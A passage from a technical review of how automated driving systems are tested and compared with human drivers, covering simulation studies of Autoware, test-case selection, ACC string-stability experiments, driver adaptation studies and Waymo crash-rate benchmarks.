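Other errors are harder to correct. If human drivers never take a certain action, P(u | s) is zero, so that action adds nothing to the criticality and the simulator is not steered towards it. Full braking on an empty road after a sensor error might be an example. Small errors also multiply, because the weight is a product over time steps. If the new vehicles take each action in a run 10 per cent more often than the human model predicts, the weight is too low by a factor of 6.7 after 20 steps.

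The crash probability in the first formula also depends on human driving. The tested system's responses aren't known in advance, so the simulator estimates the chance of a crash as if a person were driving. A poor estimate doesn't bias the final rate as long as the test includes every relevant action. But it slows the test down, because the simulator concentrates on actions that are dangerous for a human driver rather than for the ADS.

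Liu and colleagues also had to give their simulated drivers human faults, since recordings of normal driving contain very few crashes. Each driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They based the faults on a study that attributes 41 per cent of crashes to errors of recognition, 33 per cent to bad decisions, 11 per cent to poor execution and 7 per cent to sleep. They adjusted how often each fault occurred until the mix of simulated crashes resembled real statistics. Automated vehicles don't fall asleep, and they have other faults that this list omits.

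### The Michigan assessment of Autoware

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS. They first tested their simulated traffic without the ADS, and the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The researchers had already tuned the drivers' faults to crash statistics, which makes the close match less impressive.

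The first test checks Autoware on 14 basic skills, mostly with one scripted road user at a time. In the cut-in cases, for example, another car changes lanes at a constant speed and doesn't react to the tested vehicle. The researchers took realistic speeds and distances for these cases from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They rated the difficulty of each case by how hard the tested vehicle had to brake, compared with what human drivers do. They ran each case three times, and Autoware failed the skill if there was a single collision.

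Autoware passed 6 of the 14. In 79 per cent of runs it hit a pedestrian who crossed away from a crosswalk, and in 71 per cent it collided with an oncoming vehicle that strayed into its lane. Where it passed, it was often too cautious. The researchers rated its reaction to a car cutting in as ultra-conservative in 79 per cent of runs.

Two of the skills cover the same encounter from opposite sides. When Autoware was already in a roundabout and a scripted vehicle entered, they collided in 46 per cent of runs. When Autoware was entering, collisions occurred in 7 per cent of runs, and in another 78 per cent it approached more cautiously than the researchers' normal range. Autoware failed both skills, yet two Autoware vehicles might have few collisions at a roundabout because the one entering would usually wait. Testing each side against a scripted vehicle can't show whether they would.

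In the second test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps among the simulated human drivers in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human average. This rate doesn't show how safe commercial robotaxis are, because Autoware is a research platform and the simulation gave it the exact positions of other vehicles, so the test excluded perception errors.

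In several crashes, Autoware had the right of way but an aggressive driver pulled out, and Autoware reacted only once the other vehicle was in its path. This weakness matters little when the other driver gives way, but it could matter more with an ADS that relies on others to let it in.

Another fault casts doubt on an assumption behind the skills test. To certify a skill, Liu and colleagues assume that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar cases, and they define "similar" more narrowly for riskier cases. During the laps, Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout after another vehicle encroached slightly on its path, but only at certain relative positions of the two vehicles. Autoware's developers have since fixed the error. Such sudden changes in outcome between similar cases may be common when two planners react to each other, as at a merge.

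Liu and colleagues released an earlier version of the assessment in May 2025, in which they called the skills test the Driver Licensing Test. The crash rate in that version matches the 2026 figure to three digits, so the 2026 figure probably comes from the same runs and isn't an independent confirmation. The earlier version reports 6 passes out of 14 in its abstract but 8 in its introduction, and the 2026 paper reports 6.

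The researchers also tried both tests on a real track, with substitutes for other traffic and only one automated vehicle at a time. A Tesla with driver assistance faced a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms, and it passed all ten cases. A Lincoln running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles and crashed into some of them, as it had in simulation.

### Choosing test cases from recorded driving

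Track time is expensive, so testers want a small number of cases that still represent real driving. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, developed a method for choosing them. They started with 55,920 segments of normal driving and 90 crashes from the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study. Each 15-second segment has 48 features, such as the lowest speed and the distance to the nearest vehicle.

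The method selects 118 cases from this pool. It first favours cases that differ from each other as much as possible, so that the selection includes rare situations. It then weights each case so that the weighted selection resembles the whole pool. Of the 118 cases, 77 are more unusual than 99 per cent of the pool, but the weights keep them from dominating the result.

A system's Scaling Risk is its estimated crash rate divided by the human rate:

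$$SR=\frac{\Gamma}{R_{\text{human}}}\cdot\frac{\sum_j\lambda_jI_j}{\sum_j\lambda_jd_j}$$

For each case j, λ_j is the weight, d_j is the distance driven, and I_j is 1 if the system crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The paper reverses the definition of I_j at one point, but the formula makes no sense that way. Γ corrects for the large share of crashes in the pool and for the recordings that the researchers discarded. R_human is the crash rate in SHRP2, 90 crashes in about 33 million miles.

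Qian and colleagues calculated the score for two hypothetical systems that each fail five cases, and did not test an actual ADS. The system whose failed cases have large weights is 13.9 times as risky as a human driver, while the one whose failed cases have tiny weights has 0.0001 times the human risk. As a check, they scored the recorded drivers, which should give 1, and got 1.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.14.

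The other road users in all 118 cases are people whom SHRP2 recorded in the early 2010s. No case covers an encounter between two makers' automated vehicles, so these encounters carry no weight, and a system could handle them badly without affecting its score. More than half of the features also describe how the recorded driver moved, so when an ADS drives differently, the case no longer quite matches the one to which the weight was assigned.

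The test is also short, with all 118 cases together lasting just under half an hour. A system that failed at random once in 1,000 hours of driving at 30 miles per hour would crash about 12 times as often as the SHRP2 drivers, but the chance of seeing such a failure during the test would be only about 1 in 2,000. The method is better suited to finding situations that a system always handles badly.

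In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles*, researcher Feng Guo argues that makers bias early road data by choosing safe areas for their first deployments. He recommends testing an ADS in the situations that ordinary drivers face. This makes the comparison with human drivers fairer, but it ties the test to the traffic those drivers faced. Qian and colleagues note that their method works with any dataset and suggest that newer data could reflect changes in traffic. A tester could therefore repeat the selection once recordings contain enough encounters between automated vehicles.

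### Several automated vehicles in one simulation

If the other vehicles run a real ADS, the tester no longer has to guess how automated vehicles react. Huai and colleagues introduced DoppelTest in 2023. It puts several copies of Apollo, Baidu's open-source ADS, on a city map and uses an evolutionary search to find scenarios in which they collide or break traffic rules. Cavaleri and colleagues object that a search aimed directly at violations tends to find the same fault repeatedly. Their tool, EVITA, searches for varied interactions in order to produce varied failures.

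EVITA records an interaction when a vehicle changes its planned trajectory and another vehicle, a traffic light or a road sign is the likely cause. Apollo's planner sends a message with the reason for each new trajectory, so EVITA can take the cause from there. FrenetiX, a research motion planner that Cavaleri and colleagues also tested, computes a new trajectory at every step even when nothing has changed. For FrenetiX, EVITA measures how far the new plan differs from the previous one:

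$$ED=\sum_{j}\left\lVert \hat p_{i-1}(j)-\hat p_i(j)\right\rVert$$

Here p̂_i(j) is the position that the vehicle, at time i, plans to reach at time j, and the sum covers the moments that both plans include. If a vehicle shifts its plan half a metre to the left at each of 20 shared moments, ED is 10 metres. When ED exceeds a threshold and another vehicle is close enough to explain the change, EVITA counts an interaction. It then records which way the end of the plan moved (forwards, backwards, left, right or diagonally) and how far.

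The search begins with ten random scenarios. Each specifies the vehicles' starting positions, speeds and destinations, and the timing of any traffic lights. EVITA simulates them and gives each one three scores:

- the number of interactions
- how much the mix of interactions differs from the most similar earlier scenario
- the number of vehicles, where fewer is better because simple scenarios are easier to debug

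A standard algorithm, NSGA-II, then favours scenarios for which no other scenario is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. It creates new scenarios from these by moving a starting point, adding or removing a vehicle, or combining vehicles from two scenarios. This repeats until the time runs out.

Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest on six road networks and repeated every experiment ten times. FrenetiX drove on five of them: a suburban road in Asia, another in Cologne and three sections of US Highway 101. Each scenario had two to eight vehicles, and each search lasted three hours. Apollo drove on the sixth, a few blocks of Sunnyvale, California, with one junction controlled by lights and another by stop signs. Those scenarios had two to five vehicles. The paper gives the time limit for Apollo as 24 hours in one passage and 12 in another.

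With FrenetiX, EVITA produced more interactions than DoppelTest on all five networks and more types of collision. It also produced more collisions in total, except in Cologne, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. Most collisions had a relative speed of about 10 or 20 kilometres per hour and a shallow angle, which Cavaleri and colleagues attribute to failed overtaking.

With Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions and DoppelTest found 30. Cavaleri and colleagues count two collisions as unique if they differ in the point of impact, the relative speed or the angle. By that measure, EVITA found 14 unique collisions and DoppelTest found 4. EVITA also found more speeding and traffic-light violations.

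Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results support this, but the Apollo results don't. On Apollo, EVITA found more than three times as many types of collision as DoppelTest, even though the two tools triggered about the same number of interactions and DoppelTest's were slightly more varied. Something else in EVITA's search must have helped. Starting speed was one candidate, because DoppelTest starts every vehicle from rest, but EVITA kept its advantage when the researchers made its vehicles do the same.

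The experiments also can't show how much testers gain by adding automated vehicles, because both tools use several. To measure that, a researcher would have to rerun the same scenarios with human-like agents replacing all but one of the automated vehicles. Cavaleri and colleagues do this only in the crossing example above.

### From copies to different makers

Cavaleri and colleagues present EVITA as a step towards testing vehicles from different manufacturers, but each of their experiments used copies of a single system. In the notation of the merge example, they explored (A, A) encounters but not (A, B). Either kind could be more dangerous, because copies share conventions about who goes first, while different systems may react at different moments and so avoid a standoff.

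The collisions that EVITA found also can't be used to estimate a crash rate. The search is designed to create scenarios with many interactions, so the share that ends in a collision depends on how well the search works and doesn't show how often vehicles on real roads start from those positions and speeds. Each collision still shows developers a specific fault to fix.

Combining different systems in one simulation is mostly an engineering problem. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes tests of four open systems, including Apollo and Autoware, and software that connects those two to a common simulator. This software can run several vehicles, each with its own automated driver. The four systems all need different map formats, so testing them on the same road requires matching versions of one map. Commercial systems would be harder to combine because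 their makers would also have to provide their driving software.

A tester would need 30 million simulated merges without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that such a pair crashes in fewer than 1 in 10 million merges. EVITA took 76 to 92 seconds to generate and run each Apollo scenario. At that speed, one machine would need about 80 years for 30 million scenarios.

The usual form of accelerated testing can't shorten simulation tests that involve ADSs from different makers. It makes the other driver behave dangerously more often, but an ADS changed in this way no longer behaves like its maker's product. The tester can instead vary conditions outside both systems, such as starting positions, arrival times or sensor noise, and weight the results by how often those conditions occur. This leaves both systems intact, but the tester needs road data on how often they meet under each condition.

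## Track and laboratory experiments with interacting vehicles

Researchers can't easily obtain several makers' complete driving systems, but they can rent cars from competing brands that have adaptive cruise control (ACC). ACC is a driver-assistance function that keeps the driver's chosen speed or, behind a slower vehicle, a chosen time gap. Each manufacturer designs its own controller and keeps the details secret, so a line of these cars is a physical test of how separately developed systems affect one another.

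Tests with real cars have mostly been less encouraging about adaptive cruise control than early simulations, which predicted that it would smooth traffic. *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2001 study which claimed that congestion would almost disappear if 20 per cent of vehicles had driver assistance.

### String stability

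When the first car in a line slows down briefly, the car behind it slows too, and the dip in speed travels backwards along the line. Each follower has a gain, which is its largest deviation from the line's normal speed v* divided by the largest deviation of the vehicle ahead:

$$g_i=\frac{\max_t|v_i(t)-v^*|}{\max_t|v_{i-1}(t)-v^*|}$$

A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance doesn't grow from one vehicle to the next, so no follower's gain (its speed dip divided by that of the vehicle ahead) is above 1. The gains multiply along the line. If every follower has a gain of 1.2, a 1 m/s dip in the lead vehicle's speed grows to 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 m/s, at the tenth follower. With a gain of 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.35 m/s. At the first follower, the dips are 1.2 m/s and 0.9 m/s, a difference its driver would hardly notice.

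This growth has physical limits. In a line moving at 20 m/s, a constant gain of 1.2 would bring the seventeenth follower to a stop, and a driver or an emergency braking system would probably intervene before that.

Ciuffo and colleagues also use a weaker definition, under which the last vehicle's disturbance only has to be smaller than the first follower's. A line of vehicles can meet this definition even if some of them amplify the dip, as long as the others absorb enough of it.

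### A line of identical cars

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. In most of the tests, one car followed a lead car that changed speed on a fixed schedule, for example between 55 and 49 miles per hour. The researchers couldn't inspect the software, so they fitted a standard model to each car's movements:

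$$\dot v_i=k_1\left[s_i(t-\tau)-\eta-t_hv_i(t)\right]+k_2\left[v_{i-1}(t-\tau)-v_i(t)\right]$$

The first part moves the gap s_i towards the desired gap, which consists of a fixed distance η and a time gap t_h. The second part reduces the speed difference with the vehicle ahead. The constants k₁ and k₂ set the strength of the two corrections, and τ is the delay in sensing the vehicle ahead.

Without any delay, this model is string stable if

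$$k_1t_h^2+2k_2t_h\ge 2$$

and a delay makes the condition harder to meet. A longer time gap helps, and so does a stronger response to differences in speed. Gunter and colleagues fitted the model to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings. Their values put the left side of the condition between 0.3 and 0.9, far below 2, and their own analysis, which includes the delay, likewise found all 14 combinations unstable. The longest gaps weren't enough, partly because all seven cars also responded more weakly to differences in speed at that setting.

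The researchers then lined up seven copies of one model, a full-size sedan, behind a lead car at 50 miles per hour, with the shortest gap setting. The lead car slowed by 6 miles per hour. Each follower slowed more than the car ahead, and the last slowed by 25 miles per hour, at which point its ACC reached its minimum operating speed and handed control back to the driver. On average, each car amplified the slowdown by a factor of about 1.23. The model fitted to the two-car tests had predicted that the last car would slow by 21 miles per hour, so it correctly predicted that the disturbance would grow but underestimated how much.

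The seven models differed considerably in how unstable they were. In simulated lines of identical cars at the shortest gap setting, the ACC of one mid-size SUV disengaged in lines of just over four vehicles, while that of a hybrid hatchback stayed engaged in lines of up to 15. Some simulated lines ended in collisions, but the simulation left out the emergency braking systems that the real cars have.

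A gain also depends on the disturbance. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found that a 2015 electric car was also string unstable, but that lines of moderate length could still damp some disturbances. In the model above, fast fluctuations die out while slow ones grow, so a test with only one kind of disturbance can miss the instability.

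### Lines of different makes

Lines of cars from several makes are closer to multi-vendor traffic than lines of a single make. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020), in *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments*, published recordings of 11 cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC) from three test campaigns. Two campaigns took place on Italian motorways, with lines of up to five cars. The third took place on a test track in Sweden, where an Audi led a Tesla, a BMW, a Mercedes and another Audi.

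At steady speeds, the ACC cars kept more constant gaps than human drivers and varied their speed less. When the lead car slowed, they reacted late and then braked or accelerated sharply, and the disturbance grew towards the back of the line. Their response times in ordinary driving were roughly 1.6 to 2.7 seconds, whereas many traffic simulations had assumed an almost instant response. Makridis and colleagues point out that the systems could detect only one or two vehicles ahead, while an attentive person can see many more and start slowing earlier.

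On the Swedish track, the collision risk also grew from the front of the line to the back. Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speeds. With short gaps, the minimum time to collision fell from car to car, reaching 4 seconds at the last car in the example shown. A common threshold for danger is 1.5 seconds, so nobody in that line was in much danger. But Makridis and colleagues expect that a longer line could reach high collision risk even after very mild braking at the front.

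In October 2019, Ciuffo and colleagues drove ten rented cars from seven brands in a line on a Hungarian test track. In one set of tests, a robotic lead car drove at 30 or 40 kilometres per hour, braked, and returned to its original speed. The researchers repeated this with the vehicles in four orders and with several gap settings, and analysed 33 disturbances. With short gaps, the typical disturbance more than doubled between the first and last followers. With medium gaps it stayed about the same, and with long gaps it shrank to about half.

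If all ten followers took part, these changes correspond to an average gain per car of about 1.08 with short gaps and 0.93 with long ones. Both are close to 1, so a small adjustment to each controller could determine whether a long line of cars amplifies or damps a disturbance.

On a second course, with curves and slopes, the lead car kept a nearly constant speed. A change from downhill to uphill was enough to start a disturbance among the followers. In one run at 30 kilometres per hour with short gaps, the first follower slowed to 26 kilometres per hour and the last to almost 10. No cars crashed in the experiments, although drivers or automatic emergency brakes had to intervene several times. Ciuffo and colleagues also describe an earlier Dutch test in which seven cars from four makes drove almost 500 kilometres on public roads. That line of cars also became unstable, with some risk of rear-end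 collisions.

The average gain was higher in Gunter and colleagues' line of identical cars than in the Hungarian mixed line, but this doesn't show that mixing cars of different makes reduces the gain. The cars, speeds and gaps were all different, and neither experiment tested the same cars in both kinds of line.

Ciuffo and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from the general logic of commercial ACC rather than from individual manufacturers' choices. The similar results across vehicle orders support this conclusion for the line as a whole. But their figures combine the results of all the cars that occupied a given position, so one especially bad pairing could go unnoticed. Ten cars can form 90 ordered pairs of follower and leader, and the four orders tested included at most 36 of them.

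### Human drivers and newer controllers

Human drivers also cause stop-and-go waves, so string instability in ACC doesn't necessarily make traffic worse. In the Italian tests, human drivers absorbed disturbances, while ACC amplified them. This comparison is only suggestive, because the lead driver slowed down at random, so the human and ACC lines didn't face identical disturbances. Motoring Research's *Adaptive cruise control could kill the phantom traffic jam* reports that Ford and Vanderbilt University reached the opposite conclusion after comparing drivers with and without ACC on a closed course. Gunter and colleagues caution that unstable systems might still amplify disturbances less than people do.

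Better controllers are possible. Gunter and colleagues cite an experiment on a ring-shaped track in which a single automated vehicle eliminated the stop-and-go waves of the human drivers around it. *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2022) finds that ACC can be string stable in a wide range of situations if its radar tracks two vehicles ahead. This needs no communication between vehicles, so a manufacturer could introduce it without coordinating with competitors.

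Much of the physical evidence on commercial systems is old, and new research still uses it. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) uses data from OpenACC, whose original recordings date from 2018 and 2019, to compare electric and combustion cars. The study uses this database partly because Vanderbilt's two-vehicle tests contain no fully electric cars and cover a narrow range of speeds. From earlier campaigns, Ciuffo and colleagues had the impression that electric cars performed somewhat better, perhaps because electric motors respond faster. If so, results from mostly combustion cars may overstate the instability of newer cars.

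Gains still multiply along a line of vehicles with full ADSs, but the measured values may not apply, because an ADS can use more sensors, anticipate several vehicles ahead and change lanes. According to Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, studies of public driving data have found that automated vehicles keep longer time gaps than people but respond more slowly. Longer gaps make a line more stable, but slower responses make it less stable, so engineers would have to measure each system's gain.

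The ACC results also cover only vehicles following one another in a lane, so they provide no evidence about which vehicle goes first at a merge or junction, where each vehicle's decision depends on the other's.

### How people drive around automated vehicles

The simplest measure of how people adapt to automated vehicles is how closely they follow one. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues describe an experiment with an automated Chevrolet Bolt from Texas A&M University, in which people felt more comfortable behind the automated car and followed it more closely. Another field study found this only among people who trusted the technology. A Dutch experiment, in which a hidden human drove a car that appeared automated, suggested that drivers might exploit automated vehicles by merging abruptly in front of them.

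Data from public roads allow larger comparisons. In *Sharing the Road*, Huang, Wen and colleagues used Waymo's public dataset to compare the time gaps people left in 229 highway episodes behind an automated vehicle and 1,246 behind another human driver. People left shorter gaps behind automated vehicles than behind human drivers at speeds below 45 kilometres per hour, and longer gaps above 85. At 20 kilometres per hour, the fitted values imply gaps of about 1.6 seconds behind an automated vehicle and 1.8 behind a human driver. At 100 kilometres per hour, they imply gaps of about 2.0 and 1.8 seconds.

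Huang and colleagues suggest that people may be curious about automated vehicles and consider it safe to follow one closely at low speed. They had no interviews or questionnaires to test this explanation. Shorter gaps at low speed would matter for rear-end crashes into robotaxis because the driver behind has less time to react.

Other researchers doubt that such differences show adaptation. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues summarise a critique that the differences could instead come from biases in what an automated vehicle's sensors record, differences between the drivers in each group, or the automated vehicles' own driving style. People who dislike following a cautious car may overtake it and so drop out of the sample of followers. People might also keep the same distance behind an equally smooth human driver. A researcher could separate these effects by having the same people follow the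 same car on the same route and varying only whether they believe it is automated.

Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues compared Waymo and Lyft vehicles at all-way stop junctions. The automated vehicles kept larger safety margins than human drivers, but their caution could create situations that people didn't expect. The study also found notable differences between the two companies' vehicles. Some of these may come from location, since all of Lyft's data come from Palo Alto and Waymo's come from six cities. But if the vehicles really behave differently, people who are used to one maker's vehicles may misjudge another's.

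### Giving way with driver assistance

Automation may also change how people treat other human drivers. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested this with 150 pairs of people in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. Each person drove a small robot car over the internet, using live video from its camera. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road, and each driver's bonus for a round fell from a maximum of $1.50 as time passed. A driver who left the road to let the other car through slowed by 75 per cent, and both drivers lost the bonus if they crashed head-on. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

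In the game of chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves earns b, and a driver who swerves earns b − c, where c is the cost of the detour. If both go straight, they crash and earn nothing. With automatic steering, both cars swerve at the last moment instead of crashing, and each driver earns b − c*, where c* is the cost of the automatic swerve. If c* is no greater than c, a driver never does worse by going straight, so neither driver has a financial reason to give way.

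The main experiment compared no assistance, automatic braking, automatic steering and both together. Half of the pairs of drivers could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you". There were 15 pairs in each of the eight conditions. The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers gave way as part of a turn-taking pattern.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
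| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, exactly one driver gave way in 34.6 per cent of rounds with no assistance. Automatic braking raised this to 48.6 per cent, probably because it slowed the cars and gave people time to decide. Automatic steering reduced it to 4.7 per cent. When the cars had both functions, the automatic swerve took longer than a voluntary one, so taking turns would again have been profitable. People still rarely took turns, which suggests that money alone doesn't explain the change.

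Shirado and colleagues also scored how far each driver acted purely in their own interest. The share of purely self-interested behaviour rose from 13.6 per cent without assistance to 79.3 per cent with automatic steering. Part of the increase comes from the scoring method, because a swerve by the machine doesn't count as a favour to the other driver.

In another condition, 15 pairs had automatic steering for five rounds and then lost it. They didn't give way significantly more often afterwards, so Shirado and colleagues conclude that the effect persists. But with so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a partial recovery.

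The loss of turn-taking didn't make the drivers worse off in this game. Automatic steering reduced crashes, and people who had it earned more than those in any other condition, including the pairs that successfully took turns. Problems could arise when a driver who no longer gives way meets someone who depends on others giving way. Both systems in the merge example relied on human drivers to make room. If those drivers' own cars start steering automatically to avoid crashes, the drivers may make room less often than they did in the makers' old data.

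The experiment can't show how large that effect would be. Its drivers controlled toy-sized cars, faced no physical danger and met the same partner ten times, whereas drivers on a busy road rarely meet the same person again. Both drivers in each pair were human and had the same assistance, so the results apply only indirectly to traffic that mixes human drivers and ADSs.

### Why individual performance did not predict group behaviour

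Each ACC car did its own task well, keeping a steady gap and giving its driver a smooth ride most of the time. Manufacturers sold ACC as a comfort feature, and Ciuffo and colleagues note that the law didn't require manufacturers to show how ACC affected the traffic behind. An occasional late reaction would be a minor discomfort to a customer in a single ACC car, but it became a problem when the next car amplified its effect.

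Whether amplification becomes a problem can also depend on how common the system is. Suppose, for illustration, that each human driver multiplies a disturbance by 0.9 and each vehicle with a new controller multiplies it by 1.2. If three of ten followers use the controller, a disturbance shrinks to about 83 per cent of its original size by the end of the line. If seven use it, the disturbance grows to about 2.6 times its original size. Below a share of about 37 per cent, human drivers absorb the extra disturbance, so road data could show smooth traffic even though the controller amplifies every disturbance that reaches it.

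In Shirado and colleagues' experiment, group behaviour differed from individual behaviour because of how people reacted. The automatic steering did the same thing every time, and a test with a fixed obstacle would have shown that it worked. Such a test would not have included the other driver, who drove differently once both cars had the function.

Gunter and colleagues also showed that testers don't always need the whole group of vehicles. Their tests with one follower correctly predicted that a line of vehicles would amplify disturbances, because they measured the relevant property, the gain. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend that regulators require string stability of ACC and any later automated system. There is not yet a comparable single measure for merges between two makers' systems, since a vehicle that usually makes room for one maker's vehicles may compete with another's.

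## Crash statistics from deployed robotaxi fleets

Waymo's driverless fleet has the longest public crash record of any automated vehicles, and that record is the strongest evidence from past data that an automated driving system can be safer than human drivers. Waymo has updated its figures regularly for several years, so researchers can also use the record to test for stationarity, meaning whether crash rates stayed the same while the fleet, the cities and the software changed.

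### Waymo's crash rates

The table gives Waymo's rates per million miles over its 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, including crashes that other drivers caused.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
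| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury rate is based on about 183 crashes, which gives it a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78. The serious-injury rate is based on only about three crashes, compared with 57 expected at the benchmark rate, but even the upper end of the interval, about nine crashes, would be 85 per cent below the benchmark. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles.

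Waymo's advantage over the human benchmark varies a lot by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, sorted crashes into eleven types. In the current data, Waymo vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures are 88 and 169.

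The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Of 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, 736 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and other unsuitable cases. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent.

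Driverless Waymo vehicles were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers on similar roads in the same urban areas was 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent), and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower.

The judgements were subjective, but counting every "maybe" made the comparison less favourable to Waymo. The study still depends on Waymo for its mileage data and provides little evidence on rare kinds of crash. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this estimate is based on only three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's newer data include nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark.

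No similar comparison exists for other makers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies don't have to report their mileage, and only Waymo does. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise vehicles that people would probably have reported, but they couldn't calculate a rate without mileage data. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, also had a different mix of crashes from Waymo, with side-on collisions making up 29 per cent of its crashes and 17 per cent of Waymo's.

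### How a human benchmark is built

Through December 2025, Waymo had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, against a benchmark of 1.98. Over 68.6 million miles, that is about 40 crashes, compared with about 136 at the benchmark rate.

Waymo's benchmark is based on county police records and mileage estimates, and covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, the crash rate is one per 200 miles, but the crashed-vehicle rate is one per 100 miles. A fleet's data include only its own vehicles' crashes, so the crashed-vehicle rate is the fair comparison. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

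Waymo raises the injury benchmark because a federal study estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the overall benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place.

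The choice of area can matter even more. In San Francisco, Waymo uses an injury benchmark of 6.71, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for human drivers. The underreporting correction would raise their figure to about 1.87. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because their area includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where it drives most. In Phoenix, the same correction raises their human rate from 1.33 to 1.96, almost identical to Waymo's current benchmark of 1.95.

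### What makes the benchmark drift

A benchmark can be out of date because its data come from an earlier year than the fleet's. Judging by the file names that Waymo (2025) lists in its release notes, the human rates in its 2025 editions came from 2022, while its own miles ran to June 2025. Using a more recent year can introduce other problems. In Teoh and colleagues' data, the human crash rate in Phoenix rose 22 per cent from 2023 to 2024 even though crashes fell slightly, because the estimate of miles driven dropped from 24.3 billion to 19.8 billion. In San Francisco, the estimated miles rose and the crash rate fell 25 per cent. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the states report mileage.

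The mix of roads a service uses also changes as it expands. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco was 7.47 in the edition with data through December 2025, 7.25 in the edition through March 2026, and 6.71 in the edition through June. If Waymo didn't change its method, the miles added in the first half of 2026 had a benchmark of only about 5.3, probably because the service had spread to quieter areas.

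Reporting thresholds also affect the automated side of the comparison. Since 16 June 2025, makers have not had to report many crashes that cause no injury and less than $1,000 of damage. They must still report such a crash if their vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved. No human data follow this rule, so Waymo stopped using a human benchmark for crashes of all severities taken together. Makers must still report all injury and airbag crashes, so those figures are more comparable over time. Even under the new rule, most reported crashes are minor. Arizona Daily Star (2026) found that about 10.7 per cent of reported Waymo crashes from June 2025 to May 2026 involved an injury.

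Human drivers also move to newer cars over time. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that Waymo's figures might look less impressive beside new cars with modern driver assistance. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering about 25 million Waymo miles, made roughly that comparison. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90 per cent fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. This implies that the newer cars had about 20 per cent fewer claims than average. The human claim rate should therefore fall as old cars leave the road, but not by nearly enough to remove Waymo's advantage.

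Automated vehicles have so far had little influence on the human crash benchmark. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove 28.9 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area. At that pace, its yearly total would be about 0.55 per cent of the miles that people drove on similar roads in the region in 2024. A larger share could move human crash rates in either direction. Robotaxis that keep to the speed limit might calm the traffic around them, while robotaxis that stop unexpectedly might cause crashes among the drivers behind them. Either way, the benchmark would no longer represent crash rates in traffic made up only of human drivers.

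### Rising crash counts in Los Angeles

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times. Its driverless miles in Los Angeles grew from 5.0 million in 2024 to about 32.7 million in 2025, so its crash rate fell from about 13.7 to 6.7 per million miles even though the number of crashes tripled.

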